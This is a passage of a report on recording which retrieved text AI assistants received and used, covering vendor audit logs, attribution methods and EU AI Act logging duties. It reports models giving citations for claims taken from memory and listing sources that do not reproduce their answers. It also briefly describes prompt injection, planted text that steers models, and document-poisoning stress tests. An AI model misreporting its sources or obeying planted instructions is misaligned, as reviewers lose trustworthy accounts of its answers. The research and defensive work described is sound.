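The method treats a document with one extra space as new. It also does not detect changes in chunking, because the source documents stay the same. Shin therefore recommends recording the chunking settings too. For the staff assistant, the company would also need to record permissions, because the combined hash is the same for the employee who is allowed to read 31,000 chunks and the contractor who is allowed to read 400.

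## What commercial assistants and hosted search tools disclose

A developer who runs the whole pipeline can add a missing field to the log, but many organisations use a finished assistant or a search tool that runs on the model provider's servers. They have only the records the provider supplies, even though they may have to account for the answer themselves.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

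Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams that can draw on an organisation's files, emails and chats. According to Microsoft's description of the audit log, the system writes an entry for each interaction if the organisation has enabled auditing. The entry records who asked, when and in which program, and can include the name and version of the language model. A field called AccessedResources lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed to produce its response.

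Suppose the company in the travel example used Copilot and kept its policies on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The entry for the hotel question might include these fields, with invented values:

```
AccessedResources
  Name                travel-policy.docx
  Type                docx
  SensitivityLabelId  label-internal
  Action              Read
  Status              Success
Messages
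  ID 2001             isPrompt: true
  ID 2002             isPrompt: false
```

A security team can search the log for every interaction in which Copilot read a file labeled confidential. The log can also include details of any policy that blocked access to a file. It also flags files in which the system detected a prompt injection, meaning text planted to give the model instructions.

The entry is much less useful to an auditor who wants to know why the answer was 150 euros. The documented fields do not include the passages the model received, their place in the file, or the search query. The entry has identifiers for the question and the answer but not their wording, so the auditor needs another source even for the 150-euro figure.

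AccessedResources also has no field for the version of a file. If the company keeps a single policy file and someone has since changed 150 to 120, the entry now leads to a document with the right figure, and the auditor may conclude that Copilot misread it. The auditor could use the time of the interaction to identify the earlier version only if the company had kept it.

The list is also not a reliable document-level record of C, the retrieved text in the context window, because a listed document may have contributed nothing to the model's input. Microsoft does not specify whether "accessed" means that a search returned the file or that its text reached the model. The list can include files that Copilot created or modified, as well as files it tried and failed to open.

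The log contains even less about web searches. An administrator can recognise them by the value `BingWebSearch` in a plugin field, but Microsoft documents no field for the query or the text of the pages. If an employee asks the same question in another company's chatbot, the log may have no entry, because logging for most such applications requires a separate paid option.

In 2025, Copilot accessed some files without leaving a log entry. Microsoft fixed the fault on 17 August but reportedly chose not to notify customers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. If the log has no entry for a file before that date, that is therefore only weak evidence that Copilot did not access it, and customers who never heard of the fault would not know this.

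Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a separate logging gap in Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants. For about four weeks in August and September 2025, the tool did not log certain administrative actions, including some involved in sharing and publishing assistants. Microsoft restored the logging by 5 October, but in March 2026 the tool was again failing to log two of the four affected kinds of event consistently. These events do not concern individual answers, but without them a customer may be unable to tell who could use an assistant or when someone published a new version.

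### Web search on the provider's servers

A developer enables a hosted search tool by naming it in the request to the model. The model writes the search queries, the provider runs them and adds the results to the model's context, and the developer receives the finished answer. The developer's software receives the retrieved text only if the provider includes it in the response.

OpenAI's *Web search* describes a response that lists each search, usually with the query, and each page the model opened. If the model looked for a phrase within a page, the response can include that phrase too, according to *Input Items*, part of OpenAI's technical reference. Each citation gives the address and title of its source. Developers must request the `sources` field to get the sources that the answer does not cite.

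The field is worth requesting because it lets a customer check whether every cited page was among the sources the tool found. Strauss and colleagues had to make that comparison with logs the provider had trimmed. But OpenAI describes the field both as all the addresses retrieved during a search and as all those the model consulted, so it could correspond to R, the search results, or to C. Applications that still use the older Chat Completions interface cannot request the complete list.

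OpenAI documents no way to obtain the text of the pages its search tool retrieves. For image searches, developers can request each image's address and source page, and its caption if there is one. For text, they can set how much of the search results the model receives to low, medium or high, but this doesn't fix the number of tokens or sources. A developer may therefore know that a page was used without knowing whether the model received all of it or only two sentences.

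Anthropic's web search tool returns more, but the customer cannot read all of it. Each result includes the page's address, title and date of last update in readable form, and the page content in encrypted form. To continue the conversation, the customer must send the encrypted content back unchanged. Anthropic's servers then decrypt it and restore the results to the context window. They reject the request if the content is missing or altered.

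The customer can therefore archive the search results but not read them. The archived copy would be excellent evidence in a dispute if Anthropic agreed to decrypt it, but the guide describes no procedure for that. The customer could also ask the model to repeat what the page contained, but the reply would be another model output and might contain errors.

The only page text the customer can read is in the citations, each of which quotes up to 150 characters. In Anthropic's sample response, Claude answers that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The quoted extract contains the date but breaks off partway through a list of Shannon's professions and doesn't mention Petoskey. The page may well have named the place, and a reader could check the current version, but the readable text in the response supports only the date.

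A setting determines whether Anthropic's list of addresses corresponds to R or to C. In basic web search, every result enters the context window, so the list is a page-level record of C. In versions since February 2026, the default filtering described earlier makes it a record of R. A developer can switch the filtering off by allowing only direct searches. The newest version also lets a developer omit from the response the results that went to the filtering code. Anthropic offers this option for workflows that do not need the raw search content, but an operator who expects an audit should not use it.

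Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that retrieves a page whose address is already in the conversation. The tool returns the page's full text in readable form with the time of retrieval. If the developer turns on citations, each one includes the cited passage and its character offsets. Anthropic sometimes uses a cached copy of a page, so the returned text may be older than the live site. This does not harm an audit, because the auditor needs the text that the model received.

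The returned page can still differ from the model's input. The tool can filter a page with code, and it truncates any page that exceeds a limit set by the developer. Anthropic estimates that a research paper PDF is about 125,000 tokens, so a limit of 100,000 would remove about a fifth of it. For PDFs, the response contains the file itself, while the model works from text extracted from it. If the extraction garbled a table, a person reading the PDF would not notice.

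Customers cannot list everything a web search could have found, but both companies let them limit the search to permitted sites or block specific ones. If the travel company permitted only the tax authority's site, its search tool could not have returned a figure from a travel blog, and the auditor would have to look for another source of the figure. A dated copy of the permitted list is therefore a rough form of availability provenance.

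### Search in the customer's own documents

Customers can get much more of the retrieved text when the documents are their own. OpenAI's *File search* describes a hosted tool that searches files the customer has uploaded, but by default the response leaves out the search results. The sample response contains the query, an empty results field, and an answer with four citations, which all point to the same PDF without identifying a passage.

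The developer can change this with one parameter. OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists file search results among the optional outputs. The technical reference specifies a file name, a relevance score and the retrieved text for each result. With the option on, the log of the hotel question could contain the sentence about 150 euros word for word. The results record R, but OpenAI does not separately list what entered the context window. The two probably match for a single short question, because the tool is meant to supply its results to the model, but they may not match in a long conversation.

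Each result can also include up to 16 labels that the customer has attached to the file. The travel company could label the old policy with its version and the date it lapsed, and both would appear in the log beside the text. This would provide the version information that Copilot's audit log lacks, although the company would have to keep the labels correct.

Customers can also separate the search from the model call. OpenAI's *Retrieval* describes searching the uploaded files directly, without a model. A developer can then choose which results to put in the prompt and log them. Anthropic expects this arrangement for private documents. According to Anthropic's guide to search results, the customer's software supplies the passages with a source and title for each, and Claude's citations refer to those. The customer therefore has the text, but still has to save the finished request to have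 a context record.

### The tools compared

Ansari's survey from September 2026 covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Google's Vertex AI can base answers on Google Search, Google Maps or a document collection, and generates citations. Amazon's Bedrock Knowledge Bases return retrieved content with the address of each source document. The survey does not list the fields for these two services, so their rows in the table have gaps. The table also includes Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the survey does not cover.

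| Tool | Search queries | Search results (R) | Text in the context window (C) | Citations (Q) | Retrieved text the customer cannot read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, audit log | No | Items accessed, which may be R or C | No | No | None documented |
| OpenAI web search | Usually | Addresses, on request | No | Address and title | None documented |
| OpenAI file search | Yes | Text, file name and score, on request | Not listed separately from R | File name | None documented |
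| Anthropic web search | Yes | Address, title and date | Encrypted; with filtering, only part of R | Address, title and up to 150 characters | Page content |
| Anthropic web fetch | Address requested | Full page | Full page, unless truncated or filtered | Optional, with text and offsets | None documented |
| Google Vertex AI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
| Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases | Not specified | Content and addresses | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |

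For OpenAI, the last column leaves out the encrypted items that compaction produces, which may contain a summary of earlier search results.

Ansari rates retrieval and citation logging as "currently deployable", the most advanced of four levels, because all four vendors in the survey offer it. The lower levels are "near-term", for mechanisms that need roughly two to three more years; "requires R&D", for those that need five to ten; and "speculative", for ideas that no provider has put into production. A second rater checked seven of the survey's twenty ratings and agreed exactly on five. The two disagreements concerned other mechanisms. The rating for logging depends little on judgement, since the products are on sale.

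The "currently deployable" rating means that a major provider has the basic technology in commercial use. Ansari states that it does not certify the complete mechanism, which the survey defines as including the content passed to the model. OpenAI's web search does not return that content, and Anthropic's returns it encrypted. A regulator who saw only the rating could wrongly assume that customers already receive the content in readable form.

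Ansari rates the mechanism less favourably on how well it would withstand an adversary. The assessment considers adversaries in four roles, such as the company that deploys a system and the people who use it, each at three levels of capability. Six of the twelve combinations do not apply to retrieval logging. Of the other six, Ansari judges the logging partly effective against four and inadequate against two.

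One reason is that none of the four vendors provides cryptographic provenance, so a customer cannot prove which state of a collection the provider used. The logs are not tamper-evident either, and the model itself generates the citations. Anthropic rejects altered search results, but this does not fill the gap, because only Anthropic can perform the check and it covers the results of a particular search, not the collection behind them.

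### Why providers return so little text

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in its web search guide why customers cannot read the retrieved pages. Anthropic says it filters results to reduce the number of tokens, which explains what the model receives but not the encryption.

Licensing is a plausible explanation. Both companies require customers to include citations when they show search-based answers to users, and OpenAI specifies prominent, clickable links. Such rules would make sense if the providers had obligations to publishers or search suppliers. Anthropic's fetch tool returns whole pages in readable form, so the company evidently does not object in general to customers reading web text. It may treat search results differently because of the terms on which it obtains them, but it does not say so.

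Microsoft is more explicit about the terms that apply. Its guide to web search in the Azure cloud service says that the tool uses Bing under separate terms of use, and that the company's Data Protection Addendum does not apply to data sent to Bing. This matters for privacy because the model writes the query and may include details from the user's question. The separate terms do not explain why customers receive so little of the retrieved text.

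Anthropic's fetch tool opens only web addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. Anthropic says this is for security, because a model that could construct any address might be manipulated into sending private data to an outside site. The restriction limits what the model can retrieve, but customers still receive the retrieved text.

Providers also keep their own logs to detect abuse. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps these for 30 days by default and Google for 90 days as standard. Ansari does not establish that the logs contain the retrieved pages. Even if they do, the provider might delete them before an employee complains about an answer.

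A customer who needs the wording of a web page could save a copy as soon as the answer arrives. The copy will often match the version the provider used, but the provider may have used an older one, and the customer would not know which part of the page the model received. A developer using Anthropic's tools can get better evidence by having the model search first and then fetch the pages it will use. If filtering is off and the limit is high enough to avoid truncation, the response contains the text of each fetched web page as the model received it.

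## Whether text in the context window shaped the answer

A complete context record shows which text the model received, but not which parts of it affected the answer. Suppose that in the hotel example, one of the other four passages is from a guide for new staff that also gives the limit as 150 euros, and the assistant cites that guide. The model may have taken the figure from the old policy and cited the guide because the number matched, or it may have relied on both. If the old policy was once on a public website, the model may have learned the figure in training and would have given it without any passages. The context record would be the same in each case, but correcting the guide would change the answer in only some of them.

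### Citations that agree with the answer

*Cited but Unused* calls a citation correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced the claim. To tell the two apart, the paper takes a value, typically a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaces it with a false one throughout the passages, and asks the model the question again. A model that now gives the false value has followed the passages, while one that still gives the original value has answered from its training.

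The researchers tested six open models: five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. Memory supplied 1.2% of the claims in the smallest Qwen model, 13.3% in the largest, and 15.7% in Llama. These rates depend on how far the false value is from the true one. The largest Qwen model's rate was 8.5% when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Errors in outdated company documents are probably more like the small changes.

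In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers changed the passages but not their titles. A model could therefore read the original year in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" above a passage that gave 2029, and they would wrongly count its answer as recalled from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. An auditor who edits stored chunks could make the same mistake if the prompt template adds headings that contain the disputed figure.

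The models cited passages for claims from memory about as often as for other claims. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation. These citations are visibly wrong in the experiment because the passages no longer contain the claimed value. In ordinary use, the passage and the model's memory usually agree, so the same citation would look correct.

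Many developers check citations with an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. On these claims, it did no better than chance at separating those that came from memory from those that came from context. For Qwen2.5-7B, it gave the claims from memory a higher average support score (0.329 against 0.214), although none of their cited passages contained the claimed value. *Cited but Unused* attributes the failure to the fact that the check tests for agreement, and a model picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. That explains ordinary use well, but in the experiment the passages contradicted the claims, so a checker that compared dates more carefully should have caught many of them.

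*ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes a system that splits a finished answer into single claims and searches for evidence for each one. In a test on financial workflows, the system found support for 87.4% of 23,093 claims. A bank employee about to act on a claim would want to know whether it has support. But because the search happens after the model has finished writing, the evidence it finds may be text that the model ignored or never received.

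### Removing a passage and asking again

Researchers usually define a passage's influence by removal: delete the passage, generate again, and measure how much the output changes. In the notation used for the context so far, the formula in *ProvenAI* is:

influence(p) = D( P(· | q, C) ‖ P(· | q, C \ {p}) )

Here P(· | q, C) is the model's probability distribution over outputs, given question q and context C, and C \ {p} is the context without passage p. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart:

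D(P ‖ P′) = sum over y of P(y) · ln( P(y) / P′(y) )

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and removing a passage lowers the probability of one of them from 0.95 to 0.55. The influence is 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.55) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.45), or about 0.41. That answer is still the more probable one, so an auditor who compared only the most likely answers would see no change.

The software in *ProvenAI* does not expose these probabilities, so the researchers compare the outputs instead. Their score, which has a maximum of 1, gives a weight of 0.8 to the change in the answer's words and 0.2 to the change in its citations. They calculate both changes from Jaccard similarity.

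The system answered 53.53% of 7,405 HotpotQA questions correctly, using a collection of 509,300 passages. Questions in this benchmark require facts from more than one document. Mean citation fidelity was 71.55%, which measures whether the cited titles match those the benchmark lists as evidence, so a model could score well without having used the documents. The researchers switched off passage removal for the full run because testing ten passages takes about 11 generations per question, so their evidence about influence comes from a single worked example.

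In the example, the question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists. The researchers removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time. They classified one of the two cited documents as having weak influence, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the output.

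This evidence is weaker than it looks. The threshold for "influential" is normally the median score for that question, so at least half of the documents will pass it whatever their effect. The mean score was 0.97, so even the lowest of the ten must have scored about 0.65 or more. Removing almost any document, including the "weak" one, must therefore have changed the output a great deal. Much of that change may have been in the wording. Going from "Yes" to "Yes, both were American" would change the answer's score by 0.75, although the meaning is the same. The example does show that an output can be sensitive to uncited text even when its citations are clean.

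A removal test can also credit text that is not evidence. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) warns that deleting the question disrupts the output so badly that the test may assign the question nearly all the influence. An auditor should therefore leave the question and instructions in place and remove only passages.

### Two passages with the same fact

Removal has a more serious weakness when two passages contain the same fact. The invented figures below show what might happen in the hotel example if the model could answer only "150 euros" or that the documents give no limit.

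| Context | Probability of "150 euros" | Influence of what was removed |
|---|---|---|
| All five passages | 0.95 | |
| Without the old policy | 0.94 | 0.001 |
| Without the staff guide | 0.93 | 0.003 |
| Without either | 0.10 | 1.99 |

An auditor who removed one passage at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although the answer depends almost entirely on the pair.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this effect in long documents with charts and tables. One of their questions is what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92%, appears on pages 7 and 34, in a chart and a sentence on each page, but the benchmark lists only the chart on page 7 as evidence.

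The researchers gave four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, six pages at a time and masked the relevant text or charts. Of the answers that were correct without masking, 76% to 94% stayed correct when the researchers masked only the evidence that the benchmark lists, and 20% to 53% stayed correct when they masked every known copy of the fact. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct in the first test but not the second, so masking only the listed evidence would not have shown that they depended on the fact.

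Each of these figures comes from only 25 to 32 questions, which the researchers chose because the required facts had copies. In a broader sample of 154 questions, 19.5% had an exact copy of a required fact outside the listed evidence. Copies were more common in financial reports, where they affected 14 of 26 questions. They are probably common in company rules too, since handbooks and guides tend to repeat the same limits.

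Finding the copies is hard to automate. In the company's documents, a search for "150 euros" might also find the limit for gifts to clients. Yuan and colleagues tried masking every block of text that contained the key figure. This removed the answer effectively but masked three times as much of the page as a method that also checked whether each block stated the same fact. The more careful method closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking all known copies.

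Masking one copy tests whether the answer needs that copy, and masking all of them tests whether it depends on the fact. Yuan and colleagues point out that neither test reveals which copy the model used. Some methods try to divide credit among passages. ContextCite, for example, removes many random combinations of passages and fits a linear model to the results. The listed evidence scored about a third as high when a copy was present as when there was none. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* describes RISE, a method that credits a passage only for information that the rest of the context cannot supply. The old travel policy could therefore get a low RISE score because the guide supplies the same information, even if the model relied on the policy.

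### Facts the model already knows

A model may also have learned the fact in training, and an auditor can't remove that knowledge by deleting text from the prompt. *Cited but Unused* asked its questions again with no passages, and the models still produced the claimed value for 33% to 84% of the claims that came from memory and 10% to 60% of those that came from context, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value unaided for 220 claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. Testing a model without documents therefore shows what it could have answered from memory, but a model that has documents often follows them instead.

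The researchers also looked for a way to identify claims the model made from memory without altering the passages. They measured the probability the model gave the disputed value when writing it, and how uncertain the model was between alternatives at that point. With the passages present, neither measure identified these claims better than chance.

Suppose, for example, that a model would give the year 2016 a probability of 0.90 before receiving any passage and 0.97 afterwards. For a fact it did not learn in training, a passage might raise the probability from 0.05 to 0.96. The final probabilities are almost the same, but the passage raised the first by only 0.07 and the second by 0.91.

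Signals based on that change did better, with an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Removing passages one at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. But claims from memory were so rare that even with the better signal, at best 45% of the flagged claims came from memory. The experiments tested open models of up to 14 billion parameters and used only their output probabilities, so methods that read a model's internal activity might do better.

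A log of the probabilities that accompanied an answer would not be enough to show where the answer came from. The auditor also needs to run the model without the passages, and many commercial models do not provide these probabilities.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) controlled what three models knew by training them further on a set of cybersecurity texts. They then gave the models contexts that mixed passages from those texts with passages from texts left out of that training. They adapted four methods of measuring influence to label each passage as already learned or new. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

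A low influence score can mean that a passage was irrelevant or that the model already had the information. Trinh and colleagues give the example of software documentation that correctly describes a function in an older version of a library. The passage supports the answer but may score close to zero because the model learned the same thing in training. An operator that deletes low-scoring passages from its records to save space could lose the text a reviewer needs to check the answer.

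### Sentences that are enough to reproduce the answer

In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) look for a small set of sentences from which the same model gives an equivalent answer, rather than asking what happens when a passage is missing. They work with journalists who use language models to extract facts from police records, such as an officer's name in a 35-page file. Without a pointer to the evidence, a journalist may have to read the whole file to check one name.

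Their software divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by similarity to the question and answer. In one version, it adds blocks in that order until the model reproduces the answer. It then deletes sentences as long as the answer stays the same, stopping when removing any remaining sentence would change it. Across five datasets, the remaining sentences averaged about 3% to 11% of the text, and finding them cost between 1.1 and 1.4 times as much as answering the original question. Testing sentences one by one from the full text cost more than 100 times as much on one dataset.

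The researchers also asked three models to list the sentences behind their answers, then reran each question with only those sentences. On average, GPT-4o reproduced its answer in 74% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 65% and Gemini 2 Flash in 53%. Lin and colleagues say that roughly half of the provenance stated by the models can't be verified, but the share is between 26% and 47% based on their averages. Although newer models may do better than these older ones, an operator should not accept a model's own list of sources as a record of what influenced its answer.

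A set of sentences can be enough to produce an answer without being what the model used. In one example, a model is asked when a scientific paper was published, and an unrelated entry in the paper's reference list is enough to reproduce the correct year. Similarly, for the average of the numbers 1 to 5, the number 3 alone gives the right result. An answer can also have several minimal sets. For the hotel question, the software might return the sentence from the old policy or the one from the guide, depending on its search order. And if the model had learned the figure in training, it might need no sentences at all.

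Such tests also assume that the answer stays the same when the input does. Lin and colleagues repeated questions 50 times with the setting that always selects the most probable word. The exact wording still varied in about 1% to 7% of runs, although the meaning stayed the same in nearly all of them. In Suzuki's tests of commercial deployments, described earlier, some conclusions changed too. An auditor should therefore repeat the original request several times before removing anything, to learn how much the answer varies when nothing has changed.

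### The instructions and the position of a claim

The influence of a passage also depends on the text around it. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen systems questions without documents and kept the questions each system answered correctly. They then supplied a document in which they had edited one statement to support a particular wrong answer, and counted how often the system switched to that answer.

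One set of instructions told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and another allowed it to prefer its own knowledge. The stricter instructions raised the share of switched answers by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points across three sets of questions. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the share rose from about 8% to 20% for GPT-5.6 and from about 6% to 16% for Claude Opus 4.6. For Search-R1, a smaller model trained to use search, the share was already 41% under the looser instructions and rose to 50%.

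The location of the edited statement also mattered. Under the strict instructions, systems switched to the wrong answer in 37.0% of the TriviaQA cases when the statement was near the end of the document, and in 30.3% when it was in the middle. A separate check on two models confirmed this difference under the strict instructions, but the results under the looser ones were unclear.

If the staff assistant's template tells the model to trust the documents, an outdated policy is more likely to override a correct answer from training. An auditor who reran the hotel question with the same five passages but a different passage order or a newer template might get a different answer and wrongly conclude that the old policy had not mattered.

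### From a wrong answer back to a passage

TracLLM, a method from 2025, traces an output back to the parts of a long context that contributed to it. According to Trinh and colleagues, it combines removal tests with a search for the influential parts, which makes the tests practical for long contexts. One use is finding text that an attacker planted to steer the model.

In tests by its developers, which measured correct answers, TracLLM was usually the best of four methods at identifying important passages. With the largest model, the three passages it ranked highest out of six gave the same gain in accuracy as the full context. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, so the remaining passages could partly replace them. An investigator who used TracLLM on the hotel answer might find the old policy, delete it from the index, and still get an answer of 150 euros because of the guide.

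The investigator could also use the substitution method from *Cited but Unused*. If the limit were changed to 137 euros in the old policy and 163 in the guide, the figure in the new answer would suggest which passage the model tends to follow. This is only indirect evidence about the original answer, because the two passages did not conflict before the edit.

Other tools help people or models judge an error without testing influence in this way. *RAGTrace* (2025) describes an interactive tool that displays the chunks behind an answer. In its worked example, a user asks for the name of the dog in *Tom and Jerry* and finds that the information about Spike is scattered across several documents and diluted by irrelevant text.

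*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) uses a language model as a judge, which receives the question, the correct answer, the wrong answer and the reranked chunks, and chooses an error type, such as a wrong number or a failure to decline the question. The answering model in that system receives all the reranked chunks, but the one in the staff assistant receives only five of the eight. A judge given all eight would therefore probably attribute the staff assistant's error to the model misreading the current policy.

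### What the tests need from the log

The same error can spoil a removal test. If the auditor started from the eight reranked chunks and deleted the old policy, the model might answer 120 euros, and the auditor might conclude that it had originally been given two conflicting policies and used the wrong one. The five passages the model actually received contained no such conflict. A test of influence needs the exact passages in their original order, along with the question, the instructions, the model version and its settings. Auditors therefore need a context record to run these tests, but the record cannot replace them.

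Some customers cannot run the tests even with a complete archive of what their provider sent them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's web search tools, for example, do not give customers the page text in an editable form, so they cannot delete one passage and ask again. If a provider withdraws the model, customers can test only a different one, which may have learned different facts in training.

Investigating a single complaint takes a manageable number of generations. With five passages, removing each one in turn takes six generations, including one with the full context. Testing every combination, which would expose the overlap between the old policy and the guide, takes 2⁵ = 32, or 320 if the auditor repeats each one ten times. Few operators would do this for every question, but they can reserve it for disputed answers. They still have to keep the context records for every answer, because they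 can't predict which ones someone will dispute.

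## Legal duties, privacy and how long to keep the record

An operator that keeps a context record for every answer also keeps a copy of any personal or confidential text the assistant retrieved. In the European Union, the AI Act requires some systems to keep logs, while data-protection law limits how much personal data an organisation may hold and for how long. The AI Act's logging articles do not mention retrieved documents, so operators have to work out how much of a context record they need.

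### What the AI Act requires

The logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that filter job applications or assess creditworthiness. The staff assistant that answers questions about hotels is almost certainly not high-risk. The bank's mortgage assistant could be if it assessed customers' creditworthiness, but probably isn't if it only looks up rates.

The European Commission's *Article 12* sets out the main rule, which is that a high-risk system must be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events to record are those that help identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation in use. The level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", but the article gives no general list of fields.

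A bank could reasonably conclude that a credit assistant needs context records. If the assistant applied a withdrawn lending rule, a log without the rule's text or version might not reveal the problem. But a provider could answer that a log of outputs is enough to reveal bad decisions. Article 12 does not settle the matter, though the guidelines that the Commission has to issue on this part of the Act may.

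Articles 19 and 26 require both providers and deployers to keep logs. The provider is the organisation that develops a system and offers it under its own name, and the deployer is the one that uses it. Their duties, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*, are nearly identical. Each must keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A bank that deploys a system keeps the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

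Both duties cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A bank whose supplier withholds the retrieved passages, as some hosted search tools do, does not have to keep what it never received. The duties also cover only what the system generates, which gives providers a reason not to log retrieved text if they want to avoid the cost and privacy risk of storing it. Only the general standard in Article 12 limits this.

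None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Older guidance may still give August 2026, as does *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But its warning that small firms overlook proof of log retention still holds.

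The Act will apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A credit assistant launched in early 2027 and left largely unchanged might never come under Article 12. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The amendments listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leave the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. But they let the Commission limit how Articles 12 and 19 apply to certain regulated products if the safety law for those products offers at least the same protection.

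### Article 12(3) and searches for faces

One paragraph of Article 12 does list fields for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a street camera with a police database.

| Article 12(3) requires | In a face search | Nearest equivalent for the hotel question |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Start and end of each use | When the search ran | Time of the request |
| (b) The reference database | The list of wanted people | The index of company rules |
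| (c) The input data for which the search led to a match | The camera image | The employee's question |
| (d) The people who verified the results | The officers who checked the match | Anyone who reviewed the answer |

Points (b) and (c) separate the collection from the individual search, much as availability provenance differs from a record of one retrieval, and for a similar reason. A court cannot tell from the name of the list whether a particular image led to a match, or from the image whom the system could have identified.

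But point (c) covers the image used for the search, not the database entry it matched. A log of the hotel question that followed the same pattern would contain the name of the index and the employee's question but neither travel policy, which is less than a retriever log contains.

The definition of input data quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* covers data that a system receives or directly acquires and uses as the basis for its output. For a document assistant, that can fairly be read to include retrieved passages. But point (c) ties the input data to a search that led to a match, and in a document search the question, rather than the passages, corresponds to the camera image.

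Point (b) is also loose, because it does not mention the database's version or contents at the time. A list of wanted people may change daily, so its name alone would be a poor record of what the system could have retrieved.

Article 12(3) applies only to remote biometric identification. Other high-risk systems have to meet only the general standard, and Article 12 does not apply to a document assistant that is not high-risk. A lawyer could still cite Article 12(3) as a model when arguing that a credit assistant should log its searches. An opponent could reply that the legislators chose to require search records for only one use.

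### Who must explain and who holds the evidence

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot (2026) write that EU law is getting better at identifying which organisation has the legal duty when someone challenges an automated decision. They add that this organisation often lacks the evidence to explain the decision. One example is a lender that rejects an application because of an AI-assisted credit score. The lender, its software supplier, the cloud provider and the model's developer may each hold part of the evidence. Companies' connections to AI services often log inputs and outputs, but not the retrieved documents or the model version. Jankov and Piernot give no figures for how often this happens, but the commercial tools described in the previous section fit the pattern.

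The AI Act deals with part of this problem. The amended Article 25, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act, which could include retrieved text. But a lender that only deploys the system is not a party to that agreement and has to negotiate its own access. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

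Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a system listed in Annex III helps make decisions about them. A rejected applicant would then know that a log probably exists, but the article does not entitle the applicant to see it.

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other through a process called discovery, but defendants can contest its scope. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes such a dispute in a lawsuit against the health insurer UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs allege that a tool called nH Predict applied rigid criteria to care after a hospital stay, although the insurer's documents promised individual judgement by physicians. In August 2025, UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of discovery to whether the tool had replaced its medical directors in the named plaintiffs' cases. Although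 the case is not about document search, the same limit could defeat a claim about retrieval, because a complete record of one person's case would not show that the system had applied the same outdated rule to everyone.

### Logs in court

The orders that Darapaneni and colleagues discuss come from copyright lawsuits that news publishers and authors brought against OpenAI in New York. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output logs, including those that users had deleted. Willison reports in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order overrode a 30-day limit on keeping temporary chats and outputs for paying API customers. The general duty ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved and continue preserving logs associated with web domains that the publishers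 identified.

The publishers also wanted to examine the logs. OpenAI offered only conversations that matched certain keywords, but Wang rejected that offer. On 5 January 2026, a district judge upheld orders to produce 20 million logs with identifying details removed. The law firm Anderson Kill explains that the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, dating from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

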